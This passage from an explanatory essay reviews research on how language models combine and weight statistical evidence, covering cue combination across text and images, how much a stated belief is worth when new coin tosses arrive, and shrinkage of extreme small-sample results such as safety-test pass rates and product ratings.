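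GPT-4's results are harder to interpret because the urn question is difficult in a way the others aren't. A model could account for the greater variability of small samples and still wrongly treat the share of the population sampled as important. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all three questions correctly, which could be explained by either good judgement or memorised answers.

Changing a question so that its correct answer changes can help show whether a model is reasoning or reciting. If the hospitals in the hospital question had counted the days on which between 40% and 60% of the babies were boys, the larger hospital would have recorded more of them. A model reciting the textbook answer would then be wrong.

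*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, giving GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a high number mentioned beforehand. These details moved the models' answers to judgement problems by about 3 to 8 percentage points on average. Order mattered more. When the models compared two items, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which item came first. This is a concern for anyone who pastes several studies into a chatbot, because their order has nothing to do with their precision. Prompts meant to reduce bias didn't reliably help, and they lowered accuracy on the judgement problems by about 4%.

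Bini and colleagues showed some of their models charts of 40 past values from a simulated random process and asked for the next ones. The numbers were freshly generated, so the models could not answer from memory. Each value's distance from the average was a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance, plus a random amount. When the fraction is 0, the latest value carries no information about the next one, so the best forecast is the average. When it is 1, the best forecast is the latest value.

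When forecasting one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro relied on the latest value about as much as they should have. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models, relied on it too much, especially when it was least informative. The larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people also overreact to weak signals. The larger models' success on the textbook questions therefore probably did not come entirely from memory, but their judgement worsened when the task became slightly harder.

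### Estimating distances from text and images

The forecasting task offered only one source of information, but testing how a model weights evidence requires at least two, along with a measure of how noisy each one is. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) borrowed their method from research on how people combine information from different senses. In their benchmark, BayesBench, models estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. These three tasks are presented as text, images or both. In a fourth task, which uses only text, models estimate how long a conversation lasted from its transcript.

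Ma and colleagues tested nine models. They measured how much each model's answers varied when it had only text and when it had only images. They used those variances to calculate the weights that precision weighting would give to text and images, then compared each model's error when it had both with the error those weights would have produced. Precision weighting assumes that errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, so they also calculated a version that corrects for bias and correlation.

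GPT-5 Mini showed that a model can be accurate and still weight evidence poorly. Ma and colleagues express errors as a fraction of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. On the winding paths, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from images, the best image result of any model. An error 20 times smaller means 400 times the precision, so the image should have received about 0.25% of the weight. But it still pulled the combined answers noticeably away from the nearly perfect text answers. Giving the image even 10% of the weight would roughly double the error, from 0.01 to 0.022.

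Ma and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning, but GPT-5 Mini's reasoning can be turned down but not off. They think the remaining reasoning explains its accuracy on text, where a model can calculate the distance from the written description of the path. A test of accuracy on text alone would not have revealed the problem, because calculating well from one source is a different skill from deciding how much to trust another.

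Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, did better than precision weighting. Precision weighting gives only the best fixed weighted average, so a model can beat it by changing the weights from case to case, for example by relying on the image only when it is easy to read. Ma and colleagues found that a flexible, non-linear rule fit Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average.

Ma and colleagues also blurred the images to see whether the weights would change. In the task with two lengths, many models gave the blurred image less weight, as they should. They summarised such shifts with a consistency score, based on how much a model relies on expectations from earlier trials rather than on current information. Five changes should increase that reliance: constant blur, gradually increasing blur, a longer record of past trials, a warning that the data are noisy, and a statement of the range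 of recent values. In each of the three tasks with images, a change scores +1 if the reliance rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls, but 0 if the model has almost stopped using the current information. The maximum total is 15.

GPT-5 Mini scored about 12, the highest of the nine models, despite combining text and images badly. This is possible because the score doesn't measure the balance between text and image. It also counts only the direction of a change, so a model that should shift its weights by 30 percentage points gets full marks even if it shifts them by one point or not at all.

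### When text and image disagree

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured the size of the shift as well as its direction. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed six open models a ruler with a red marker. The marker was a blob, either sharp or blurred to one of six degrees. An accompanying sentence gave the marker's position, either exactly or as a range such as 0.3 to 0.5. The two sources often disagreed slightly, so they could work out from each answer how much the image had influenced it.

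They compared this influence with the ideal weight at all 36 combinations of blur and range. A slope of 1 means the model's weight on the image rises by 10 points when the ideal weight rises by 10, and a slope of 0.5 means it rises by 5. The ideal weight depends on how a reader should interpret the stated range, so each model has two slopes.

| Model | Slope if the range is a bell curve | Slope if all values in the range are equally likely |
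|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models moved in the right direction, but most moved much too little. The right-hand column is the fairer standard for this experiment because "between 0.3 and 0.5" literally allows any value in the range and none outside it. In a study's confidence interval, however, values near the middle fit the data better than values near the ends. The left-hand column is therefore closer to the standard needed for reading research, and by that standard two of the models did very well on average.

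Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A model that gave the image a weight of 0.3 on average was often copying the text most of the time and reading the image the rest of the time, rather than blending the two. This matters a great deal to an official who asks a chatbot only once. Averaging two equally precise sources halves the variance of the error, whereas picking one at random leaves the variance as large as with one source alone, even though the average weights look perfect.

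The models also handled extreme cases badly. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the images much harder to read, five models gave the image an average weight of at most 0.07, against an ideal of 0.02 to 0.20. Qwen3-VL-32B gave a sharp image a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated the position exactly.

Prior expectations also had some influence on the models' answers. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for example. The models were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the image when the question named the object than when it said "object". For five of the six models, this effect grew relative to the visual evidence as the colours faded, which is the direction Bayes' rule requires. A model summarising studies on a familiar topic might likewise lean towards its prior expectations, especially when the studies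 are weak.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied questions with words for answers. A passage might describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. They used 2,765 such conflicts, made the passages less reliable by replacing words at random, and blurred the images. For each of four small open models, they measured the odds it gave to the text's answer over the image's answer. They then fitted a simple formula:

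log odds = prior + b_text × e_text + b_image × e_image

Here e is how far each source moves the log odds by itself, and b is the weight the model gives that source when it has both. If the sources are independent, both weights are 1 under Bayes' rule.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the cases where both were degraded. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation, far more than a rule of following the more confident source. The weights also worked when the researchers blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to support their answers less firmly. But the weights were biased, with text evidence getting between 0.56 and 1.45 times the weight of image evidence, depending on the model and the type of image.

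A model's choice of source does not reveal this bias. On photographs of everyday scenes, the text alone moved Qwen3.5-4B's log odds by an average of 4.8, and the image alone moved them by 1.7 in the opposite direction. Although the model gave the text less weight (0.48) than the image (0.71), the text still had the larger effect, 2.3 compared with 1.2. Earlier researchers had described such behaviour as blind faith in text. Barua and colleagues attribute much of it to the passages stating their answers outright, while the models had to interpret the images.

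These models blended their sources, while Xie and Alanwar's often copied one of them. Much of the difference is probably due to what each study measured. Barua and colleagues measured the probabilities behind an answer, which can change smoothly while the answer itself stays the same. Xie and Alanwar recorded the answers, and had each model always choose its most likely next word. A drop in a source's reliability may therefore change a model's probabilities without changing its answer.

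### From blurred images to standard errors

Blur makes an image harder to read, so it affects a model's answer even if the model knows nothing about statistics. But a model can read a printed effect perfectly while ignoring its standard error. A model that weights blurred images well is therefore only weak evidence that it will use standard errors well, just as people's skill at weighing sight and touch doesn't carry over to sample sizes. Xie and Alanwar's sentences come closest to a written finding because they included uncertainty in words and numbers, but the other source was still a picture.

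The picture experiments are also simpler than evidence synthesis in that both sources describe the same marker or path, so there is no heterogeneity to allow for. The correct weights depend on how accurately each model reads each source, which researchers have to estimate separately for every model. With published studies, precision is a property of the study, so the correct weights for a given set of assumptions are the same for every model.

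If the slopes did carry over to written findings, the job-training example gives an idea of how far off the pooled estimate would be. Suppose a model correctly weights all three studies equally when their standard errors are equal. When the pilot's standard error rises from 2 to 10, its weight should fall from 33% to 2%. With a slope of 0.82, it would fall only to about 8%, and the pooled estimate would be 4.3 points instead of 3.3. With a slope of 0.11, it would fall only to 30%, and the estimate would be 8.1 points, close to the unweighted mean.

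Nearly all these experiments tested quick answers. Bini and colleagues asked for the choice before the explanation, and Ma and colleagues told their models not to reason. A model that writes out its working could calculate the weights instead of estimating them. Barua and colleagues have a little evidence on whether reasoning changes the result. They let their four models reason for up to a few hundred words and then choose between the two answers. When the order of the options didn't change the choice, the models picked the answer they had already favoured 75% to 82% of the time.

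## How many observations a belief is worth to a model

An official who reads a second study has to decide how far to change their mind. That depends on how much evidence the first study contained, which the official's current estimate doesn't show. The same problem arises when a chatbot has already given an estimate and the official pastes in another result.

Coins make the problem easy to see. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in 2 tosses and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. An observer who starts out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should predict heads on the next toss with probability

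p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The predicted chance of heads is 50% for both coins. If each coin then lands heads once more, the prediction rises to 60% for the first but only to 51% for the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models distinguish the prediction a belief gives now from the number of new observations the belief is worth. Griffin and Tversky called the second property weight, but Li and colleagues infer it from how an answer changes when new evidence arrives.

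### An exchange rate between old and new evidence

To measure what a belief is worth, the researchers give a model some evidence about a coin, such as 64 tosses, and vary the share of heads. They then add m new tosses, usually 16, and vary the share of heads in those as well. A straight-line formula summarises the model's answers:

answer = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

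Here a is how much of the old belief remains in the answer, S is how much the new tosses contribute, and c is a constant. The old belief is then worth

w = m × a / S

new observations. For an ideal observer with n old tosses, the formula for p gives a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2). The ratio a/S is therefore n/m, and w equals n, the number of tosses the observer has really seen.

The table shows a worked example with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. The model's answers are invented, but they resemble those of the largest open models in the experiment.

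| Old tosses | New tosses | Ideal observer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 26% | 27% |
| 16 heads in 64 | 12 heads in 16 | 35% | 44% |
| 48 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 65% | 56% |
| 48 heads in 64 | 12 heads in 16 | 74% | 73% |

When the old share of heads rises from 25% to 75% and the new tosses stay the same, the ideal observer's answer rises by 39 points. Dividing by the 50-point change gives a = 0.78. The same change in the new tosses raises the answer by just under 10 points, which gives S = 0.195 and w = 64. For the same two changes, the model's answers rise by 29 and 17 points. This gives a = 0.58, S = 0.34 and w = 27, so the model treats the 64 old tosses as if they were 27.

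The model and the ideal observer almost agree in the first and last rows, where the old and new tosses point the same way. A test in which new evidence never conflicts with old could therefore easily miss the error. Using a ratio also helps because some models squeeze all their answers towards 50%, which shrinks a and S in the same proportion and leaves w unchanged.

### Records and summaries of the same tosses

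Li and colleagues tested nine open chat models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Each prompt contained either a record, which listed every coin toss in order, or a summary, which gave only the numbers of heads and tails. The order of the tosses carries no information about the coin's bias, so both formats should affect a model's estimate equally. The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same figure for both. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

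Depending on the model and question, the models treated 64 tosses as if there were between 20 and 53 when given a record of them, and between 9 and 151 when given a summary. The table gives the results for six of the nine models, all from the Qwen family, and the correct value for every entry is 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
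|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were not more accurate. The six models with up to 32 billion parameters were off by a factor of 2.1 on average, and the three largest by a factor of 2.5. When asked about the next toss, the largest models gave records and summaries similar weight, but at most slightly more than half the weight they should have. When asked about the next 100 tosses, they differed in which form they gave more weight.

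The three smallest models gave too little weight to the sample size stated in a summary. A summary of 64 tosses should count eight times as much as a summary of 8, but in these models it counted 0.7 to 3.5 times as much. Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite mistake and counted it 15 times as much. People are not obviously better than the three smallest models. The Stanford students' answers imply a factor of only 1.4, although that experiment measured confidence, not resistance to new evidence.

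Li and colleagues made a simpler comparison that needs no fitted formula. They picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same probability for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, the answer based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the answer based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the answer based on the record moved 2.5 times as far. In Qwen3-32B, the two answers moved equally far, but the model treated the summary as worth five times as much as the record when the question was about 100 tosses.

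Sixteen new tosses also generally moved the answer about twice as far when the prompt gave them as counts instead of listing each one. What the question asked about had the largest effect when the only old evidence was a source's statement of the probability of heads. When the question was about 100 tosses, no amount of new evidence in the test moved Llama-3.1-8B from that figure, but the same statement was worth only 54 tosses when the question was about the next toss.

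### Re-reading the evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep an answer without tracking how much evidence supports it. Each time a question arrives, the model works out the answer again from the text it has been given, and the weight it gives the earlier evidence depends on what it picks up when it rereads. A different layout or question changes what it picks up, even if the evidence is the same.

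Li and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B re-reads the record or carries a running total forward. They hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the processing that comes after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with the hidden ones in view, so it could still have used a running total. It apparently did not, because the record's worth fell from 14 tosses to 4 and its influence on the current answer fell by a similar proportion. This fits the re-reading account, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a separate store of evidential weight.

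In another test, researchers changed a model's internal activity by adding the pattern that distinguishes records with many heads from records with few. This moved the current answer about as much as real tosses would have. After 16 new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of this change, compared with 42% of a difference produced by real records. The change stayed when a neutral passage about a library replaced the new tosses, so the altered answer looked like one based on real tosses until new evidence arrived.

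By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B kept between 34% and 61% of the implanted change, compared with 29% of a natural difference. This might be because most of its layers pass a running internal state forward instead of attending to all the earlier text, but it was the only model of its kind in the test. Li and colleagues also wrote down seven predictions before running the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and 8 of the 14 cases they could check came out as predicted. The re-reading account is plausible for the small models but far from settled for models in general.

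An experiment on factual questions gives this some indirect support. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then let it revise its choice, usually after advice from another model. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first choice and 33% of the time when it could not. Seeing its own answer gave the model almost no new information about the city, yet made it much less likely to change that answer. The model also gave opposing advice more weight than it should have under Bayes' rule.

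### Writing the counts down

These failures occurred when models had to answer immediately. When Li and colleagues let three of the open models reason first, most of the problem disappeared.

| Model | Record, direct answer | Summary, direct answer | Record, after reasoning | Summary, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 63 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 23 | 58 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 17 | 16 | between 58 and 67 | 65 |

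The written reasoning shows how this happened. In at least 94% of cases where new tosses had arrived, the model added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total. Once the old count was written as a number, the model included it at full value. Barua and colleagues' small models mostly kept their original choice after reasoning, but they were choosing between a passage and a picture, so they had no counts to add.

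The models were weakest at counting the tosses. After reasoning about a record of 64 tosses, they gave the proportion implied by the true counts in only 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 99% when given a summary. When they miscounted, they nearly always based their answer on the wrong count. Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched its miscount in 179 of 183 cases. Most of these errors were presumably small, since the models still gave the records close to the right weight. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%.

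Writing a number down helps only if the number is about right. In a separate test, the researchers made models state a count without reasoning and then give an estimate. Qwen3.8-27B counted the heads in a record of 64 correctly only 7% of the time, and the wrong counts made its estimates worse. Before it counted, its estimates followed the true share of heads almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.97, but afterwards the slope fell to 0.68. Careful counting also takes many tokens, the word fragments in which models write. For a record of 64 tosses plus the new ones, the three reasoning models typically produced between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, more than twice what they needed for a summary.

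Commercial models did much better than the open ones, even with little or no visible reasoning. When the evidence came from 64 tosses, Gemini 4 Argon's answers implied a weight of 58 to 64 tosses, and Claude Opus 5.5's implied 66 for both records and summaries. GPT-6 Sol gave records about their full weight, at 67 to 72 tosses, but it weighted a summary only 0.73 times as heavily as a record when asked about 100 tosses and 0.55 times as heavily when asked about the next toss. If an official gave GPT-6 Sol a summary and then new data, its estimate would therefore move too far.

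The format of the test does not explain the commercial models' success. Li and colleagues gave the same prompts to Qwen3-235B, which treated a record of 64 tosses as worth 16 to 18 observations and a summary as worth 44 to 103. Nobody outside the companies can say what does explain it. The researchers switched reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, although Gemini still reasoned on 5% of the prompts. They could only turn it down for Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned on 98% of the prompts, typically for about 156 tokens, which is enough to add up a few counts. Open models did not improve with size up to 397 billion parameters, but that pattern does not hold for the best commercial models.

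### Wider tests of Bayes' rule

Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether a model's current prediction was right. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models sequences of coin flips. The models were initially biased towards heads but then broadly followed Bayes' rule. To match their predictions closely, though, the researchers had to shrink the running counts of heads and tails by a constant factor before adding each new flip. The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models.

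A discount factor γ limits how many observations a belief can be worth, because the discounted total of past flips levels off at 1/(1 − γ). The model with the longest memory would therefore treat even a very long record as about 11 flips, and the model with the shortest as about 1.5. Some forgetting was sensible in this test because the coin's bias changed halfway through. Li and colleagues removed this reason to forget by telling their models that the coin's bias was fixed.

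Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models without needing to know the correct prediction. If a model generates further coin tosses from its own predictions, those predictions should not change on average, because the generated tosses add no new information. The models they tested mostly met this condition when the generated sequence was half as long as the real one, but violated it more often when it was twice as long.

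Larger models can become better at ranking evidence by strength while still updating too little on it. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how far a sentence of evidence changed a model's odds between two options, such as two favourite novelists, and compared this with the change that the model's other probabilities implied. The two correlated more strongly in larger models, up to 14 billion parameters. But a correlation can be high even when a model moves too little, as long as it moves further for stronger evidence. All the models updated too little, and even the largest moved less than half as far as it should have.

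The error also changes direction between studies. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench* (not Ma and colleagues' benchmark of the same name), showed seven open models up to 100 coin flips and tracked their predictions. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models' predictions also differed visibly depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time in a conversation or all in one prompt. All seven were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old.

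Models do much better in tests that allow reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built a simulated laboratory in which a model has to identify a protein from a series of measurements. They invented new proteins, properties and experiments for each round so that the model couldn't rely on memory, and compared its probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. Models generally broke the rule without reasoning, but modern models that could reason calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even on problems with no exact formula. These calculations are much harder than adding two counts, so the benefit of reasoning isn't limited to coins.

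Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide in how much the form of evidence matters. They asked 20 models to choose between gambles, describing each one either by its odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of conversational models depended heavily on the description, while those of reasoning models changed only modestly. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

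There is also evidence that capable models draw on the same belief when they answer different questions about a case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each case, using cases from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For the most capable models, one number inferred from some of the answers about a case predicted the others well, as it would if the model had a single degree of belief about that case.

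Smolin and Wilder's finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because Smolin and Wilder studied what models believe at one moment, not how firmly they believe it. Two models could each give consistent answers across all 16 questions and still react very differently to new evidence. Even so, the finding makes it less likely that rewording a question will change a strong model's current estimate much, and it comes from more realistic problems than coin tosses.

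### From coin tosses to studies

A study's standard error can be used to calculate how many coin tosses would give an equally precise estimate. The precision of a proportion near 50% is 4n, where n is the number of tosses. In the job-training example, the pilot has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it is as precise as a proportion from 25 tosses. Each large trial has a standard error of 2 points, so it is as precise as a proportion from 625.

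Suppose the official first tells a chatbot about the northern trial, which found an effect of 4 points, and later adds the pilot, which found 20. If the true effect is the same in both places, the combined estimate should be (625 × 4 + 25 × 20)/650, or 4.6 points. The open models treated summaries of 64 tosses as if they were worth anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. If the chatbot misjudged the trial by the same proportions, its estimate could be as high as 7.5 or as low as 4.3. Undervaluing the trial causes the larger error because it gives more influence to the small pilot, whose result is far from the trial's. Tests with small samples and extreme results would be needed to show whether models overreact to such results in practice.

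This calculation assumes that errors on 64 tosses carry over to studies with hundreds or thousands of participants, which nobody has shown. Studies are also harder to combine than tosses. Every toss carries the same amount of information, so a reasoning model needs only to add up heads and tails. With studies, it may have to work out a standard error from a confidence interval, square it, and decide how much effects vary from place to place.

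Models can't work out a sample size by reasoning if the text leaves it out. When the old evidence was a source's stated probability without a sample size, the three reasoning models gave it the weight of only 3 to 9 tosses, using different methods. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used the new tosses alone, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. A model faces the same choice when a press release reports an effect without a standard error or sample size.

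Ordinary evidence often doesn't come as a countable number of observations. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models testimony from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation, and small models' beliefs correlated less. But the calculation used another model's ratings of how strong each piece of testimony was. People broadly agreed with those ratings, but they are still judgements, so this kind of test can't measure the size of an error as precisely as a test with coin tosses can.

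Coin tosses are a closer match for long conversations. To save space, chatbots and agents often replace earlier text with a summary, which reduces a record to a few numbers or a bare conclusion. Li and colleagues warn that a model working from the summary may give the same answer as it would from the full text, but respond differently to the next result. Since some models overvalue summaries and others undervalue them, no single correction would work for all. Li and colleagues recommend that summaries keep the amount of evidence as well as the conclusion, but results from the smallest models show that this is not enough unless the model also uses that number in its calculation.

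## Extreme results from small samples

Misjudging the amount of evidence matters most when a striking result rests on few observations. Suppose the official must choose between two chatbots for job centres. One passed 19 of 20 safety tests (95%), and the other passed 880 of 1,000 (88%). A summary that gives only the percentages makes the first look clearly safer.

### Shrinking a small result

The official also knows something about chatbots in general. Say that earlier systems passed about 80% of such tests, and that the official holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from 50 tests with 40 passes. The expectation then enters the calculation as one more finding:

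estimate = (40 + passes) / (50 + tests)

This gives 59/70, or 84.3%, for the first chatbot and 920/1,050, or 87.6%, for the second, so the ranking reverses. The first result falls by almost 11 points and the second by less than half a point. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 would give only 85.7%. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each result towards the typical value.

The reversal depends on the average pass rate we expect and how much weight we give it. Giving the expectation the weight of 50 tests is about right if the true pass rates of earlier systems have a standard deviation of just under 6 points. If those rates varied more, their average would be a poorer guide to the next system and should get less weight. The chatbot with 19 passes stays ahead if the expectation has the weight of fewer than about 18 tests, or if earlier systems averaged more than 85%. Even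 on the original assumptions, there is nearly a one in four chance that that chatbot really is safer, so running more tests on it would be worthwhile.

The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion makes a small sample with an extreme result look more precise than it is. For 19 passes in 20, it gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval from 85% to an impossible 105%. For 20 passes in 20, it gives zero, so precision weighting would give that result all the weight. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars, which rely on large samples, are often far too narrow for small AI benchmarks. They recommend Bayesian and other methods that work better with few test items.

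### Why small samples fill both ends of a ranking

If 200 equally safe chatbots each have a true pass rate of 88%, and half take 20 tests while half take 1,000, the chatbots with 20 tests will almost certainly get both the best and the worst scores. About 29 of those 100 will score 95% or more, and about 21 will score 80% or less. Almost certainly none of the 100 with 1,000 tests will score that high or that low, because their standard error is only about 1 percentage point.

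*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) ranked language models by people's ratings of their answers, then repeated the ranking with smaller groups drawn from the same 1,246 people. Each pair of models was compared about 168 times when everyone was included, but only about once in groups of 10, where almost any model could rank near the top.

Someone who picks the most impressive findings from a collection will mostly pick small studies whose results were inflated by chance. A model asked for the highlights of twenty studies could do the same, unless it first shrinks the estimates from small samples toward the average.

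### Good and bad statements about two groups

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in language models, though they were studying whether models see relationships that the data don't support. In one task, a model reads 39 statements about the behaviour of animals from two communities and then chooses a teammate from one of them. Community A has 18 good statements and 8 bad ones, while community B has 9 good and 4 bad, so the share of good behaviour is 69% in both.

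People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, while nine models chose it 15% of the time on average. In a similar task about investing in a large or a small company, the figures were 40% for people and 31% for the models. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Mai and colleagues treat any rate below 50% as a sign of an illusion, since the two shares are equal. That standard is questionable because shrinkage can also favour community A. If you expect strangers to behave well half the time, and give that expectation the weight of 10 statements, your estimate is 64% for community A and 61% for community B. Someone who has to choose should then pick A every time. A forced choice also doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers A, so a rate of 12% could reflect a tiny difference between the two estimates.

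The control experiments are more informative. Mai and colleagues changed the statements about community A but kept the 9 good and 4 bad ones about community B. The table shows how often four of the models chose B.

| Community A | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 good, 8 bad | 5% | 12% | 17% | 32% |
| 16 good, 8 bad | 22% | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| 9 good, 4 bad | 37% | 41% | 52% | 48% |
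| 7 good, 6 bad | 70% | 71% | 80% | 61% |

In the second row, the models still preferred community A, although B has a slightly better record (69% against 67%). Mai and colleagues conclude that a larger volume of evidence can override a better rate. Shrinkage towards 50% can also explain the preference, because A becomes the better choice if that prior expectation counts for more than about five statements.

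A simpler possible explanation is that the models were just counting good statements, which would make them favour large groups regardless of precision. In every column, they chose B more often as the number of good statements about A fell. The last row can't rule this out, because the community with the better rate there also has more good statements. Mai and colleagues' study of the internal activity of three open models also supports this explanation. In the animal task, a reminder to be careful about unsupported patterns made that activity respond more to bad behaviour. When the researchers imitated this effect directly in the models' activity, the models chose B 18 to 29 percentage points more often.

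These experiments varied the amount of evidence at least partly separately from the rate. But no group had fewer than 12 statements and no rate was above 69%, so the experiments never tested a small sample with an extreme result. People in Griffin and Tversky's coin experiments gave too little weight to sample size, whereas these models leaned towards the larger group.

### Ratings and review counts

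A more familiar version of the problem occurs in online shopping, where a product has an average rating and a number of reviews. Rules that a computer finds in data likewise have two numbers, one for how often the rule holds and one for how many cases it covers. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) predicted that when people see both numbers, only the first will make a rule seem more plausible.

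Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave models real offers from several Amazon sellers of the same product and recorded how often each model chose the seller with the highest average rating, the most reviews or the lowest price. Models differed widely. GPT-4.1 Nano tended to favour high ratings, while Llama 3.1 8B put more emphasis on price. Because the offers were real, a seller with many reviews might also have been cheaper or better rated, so we can't tell from the choices how much rating or review count mattered by itself.

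In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in a simulated shop. For 14 of the models, having the higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people. A small lead in rating raised it nearly as much as a large one, which is worrying because small differences between averages are often noise. But Cherep and colleagues did not vary the number of reviews, so the models might have behaved differently if a rating had obviously rested on very few.

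The best design so far is in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025). They showed models a page of eight products and randomly and independently changed each product's price, rating and number of reviews. They then fitted a formula that gives each product a score and converts the scores into probabilities of being chosen. The table starts from a product that a model would choose 10% of the time, and its last two columns are calculated from the formula.

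| Model | Chance after adding 0.1 stars | Chance after doubling the reviews | Increase in reviews worth 0.1 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | 12.9% | 3.3 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 15.6% | 3.1 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.0% | 13.6% | 2.9 times |

All three models therefore gave a tenth of a star about as much weight as a threefold increase in reviews. Whether that is sensible depends on the number of reviews. If individual reviews have a standard deviation of one star, the average of 20 reviews has a standard error of 0.22 stars, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.02 and the same lead is probably real.

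Allouah and colleagues' formula can't capture this, because it adds separate bonuses for rating and number of reviews. Under the formula, an extra 0.1 stars is worth the same with 20 reviews as with 2,000, and extra reviews always help. With precision weighting, extra reviews would help a product whose rating was unusually high and hurt one whose rating was unusually low. The models may simply have treated a large number of reviews as a sign of popularity. The data are public, so somebody could check whether ratings counted for more when there were more reviews. The answer might still be unclear if most products had thousands of reviews, since sampling error would then be negligible for nearly all of them.

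### Overreaction to new and contrary evidence

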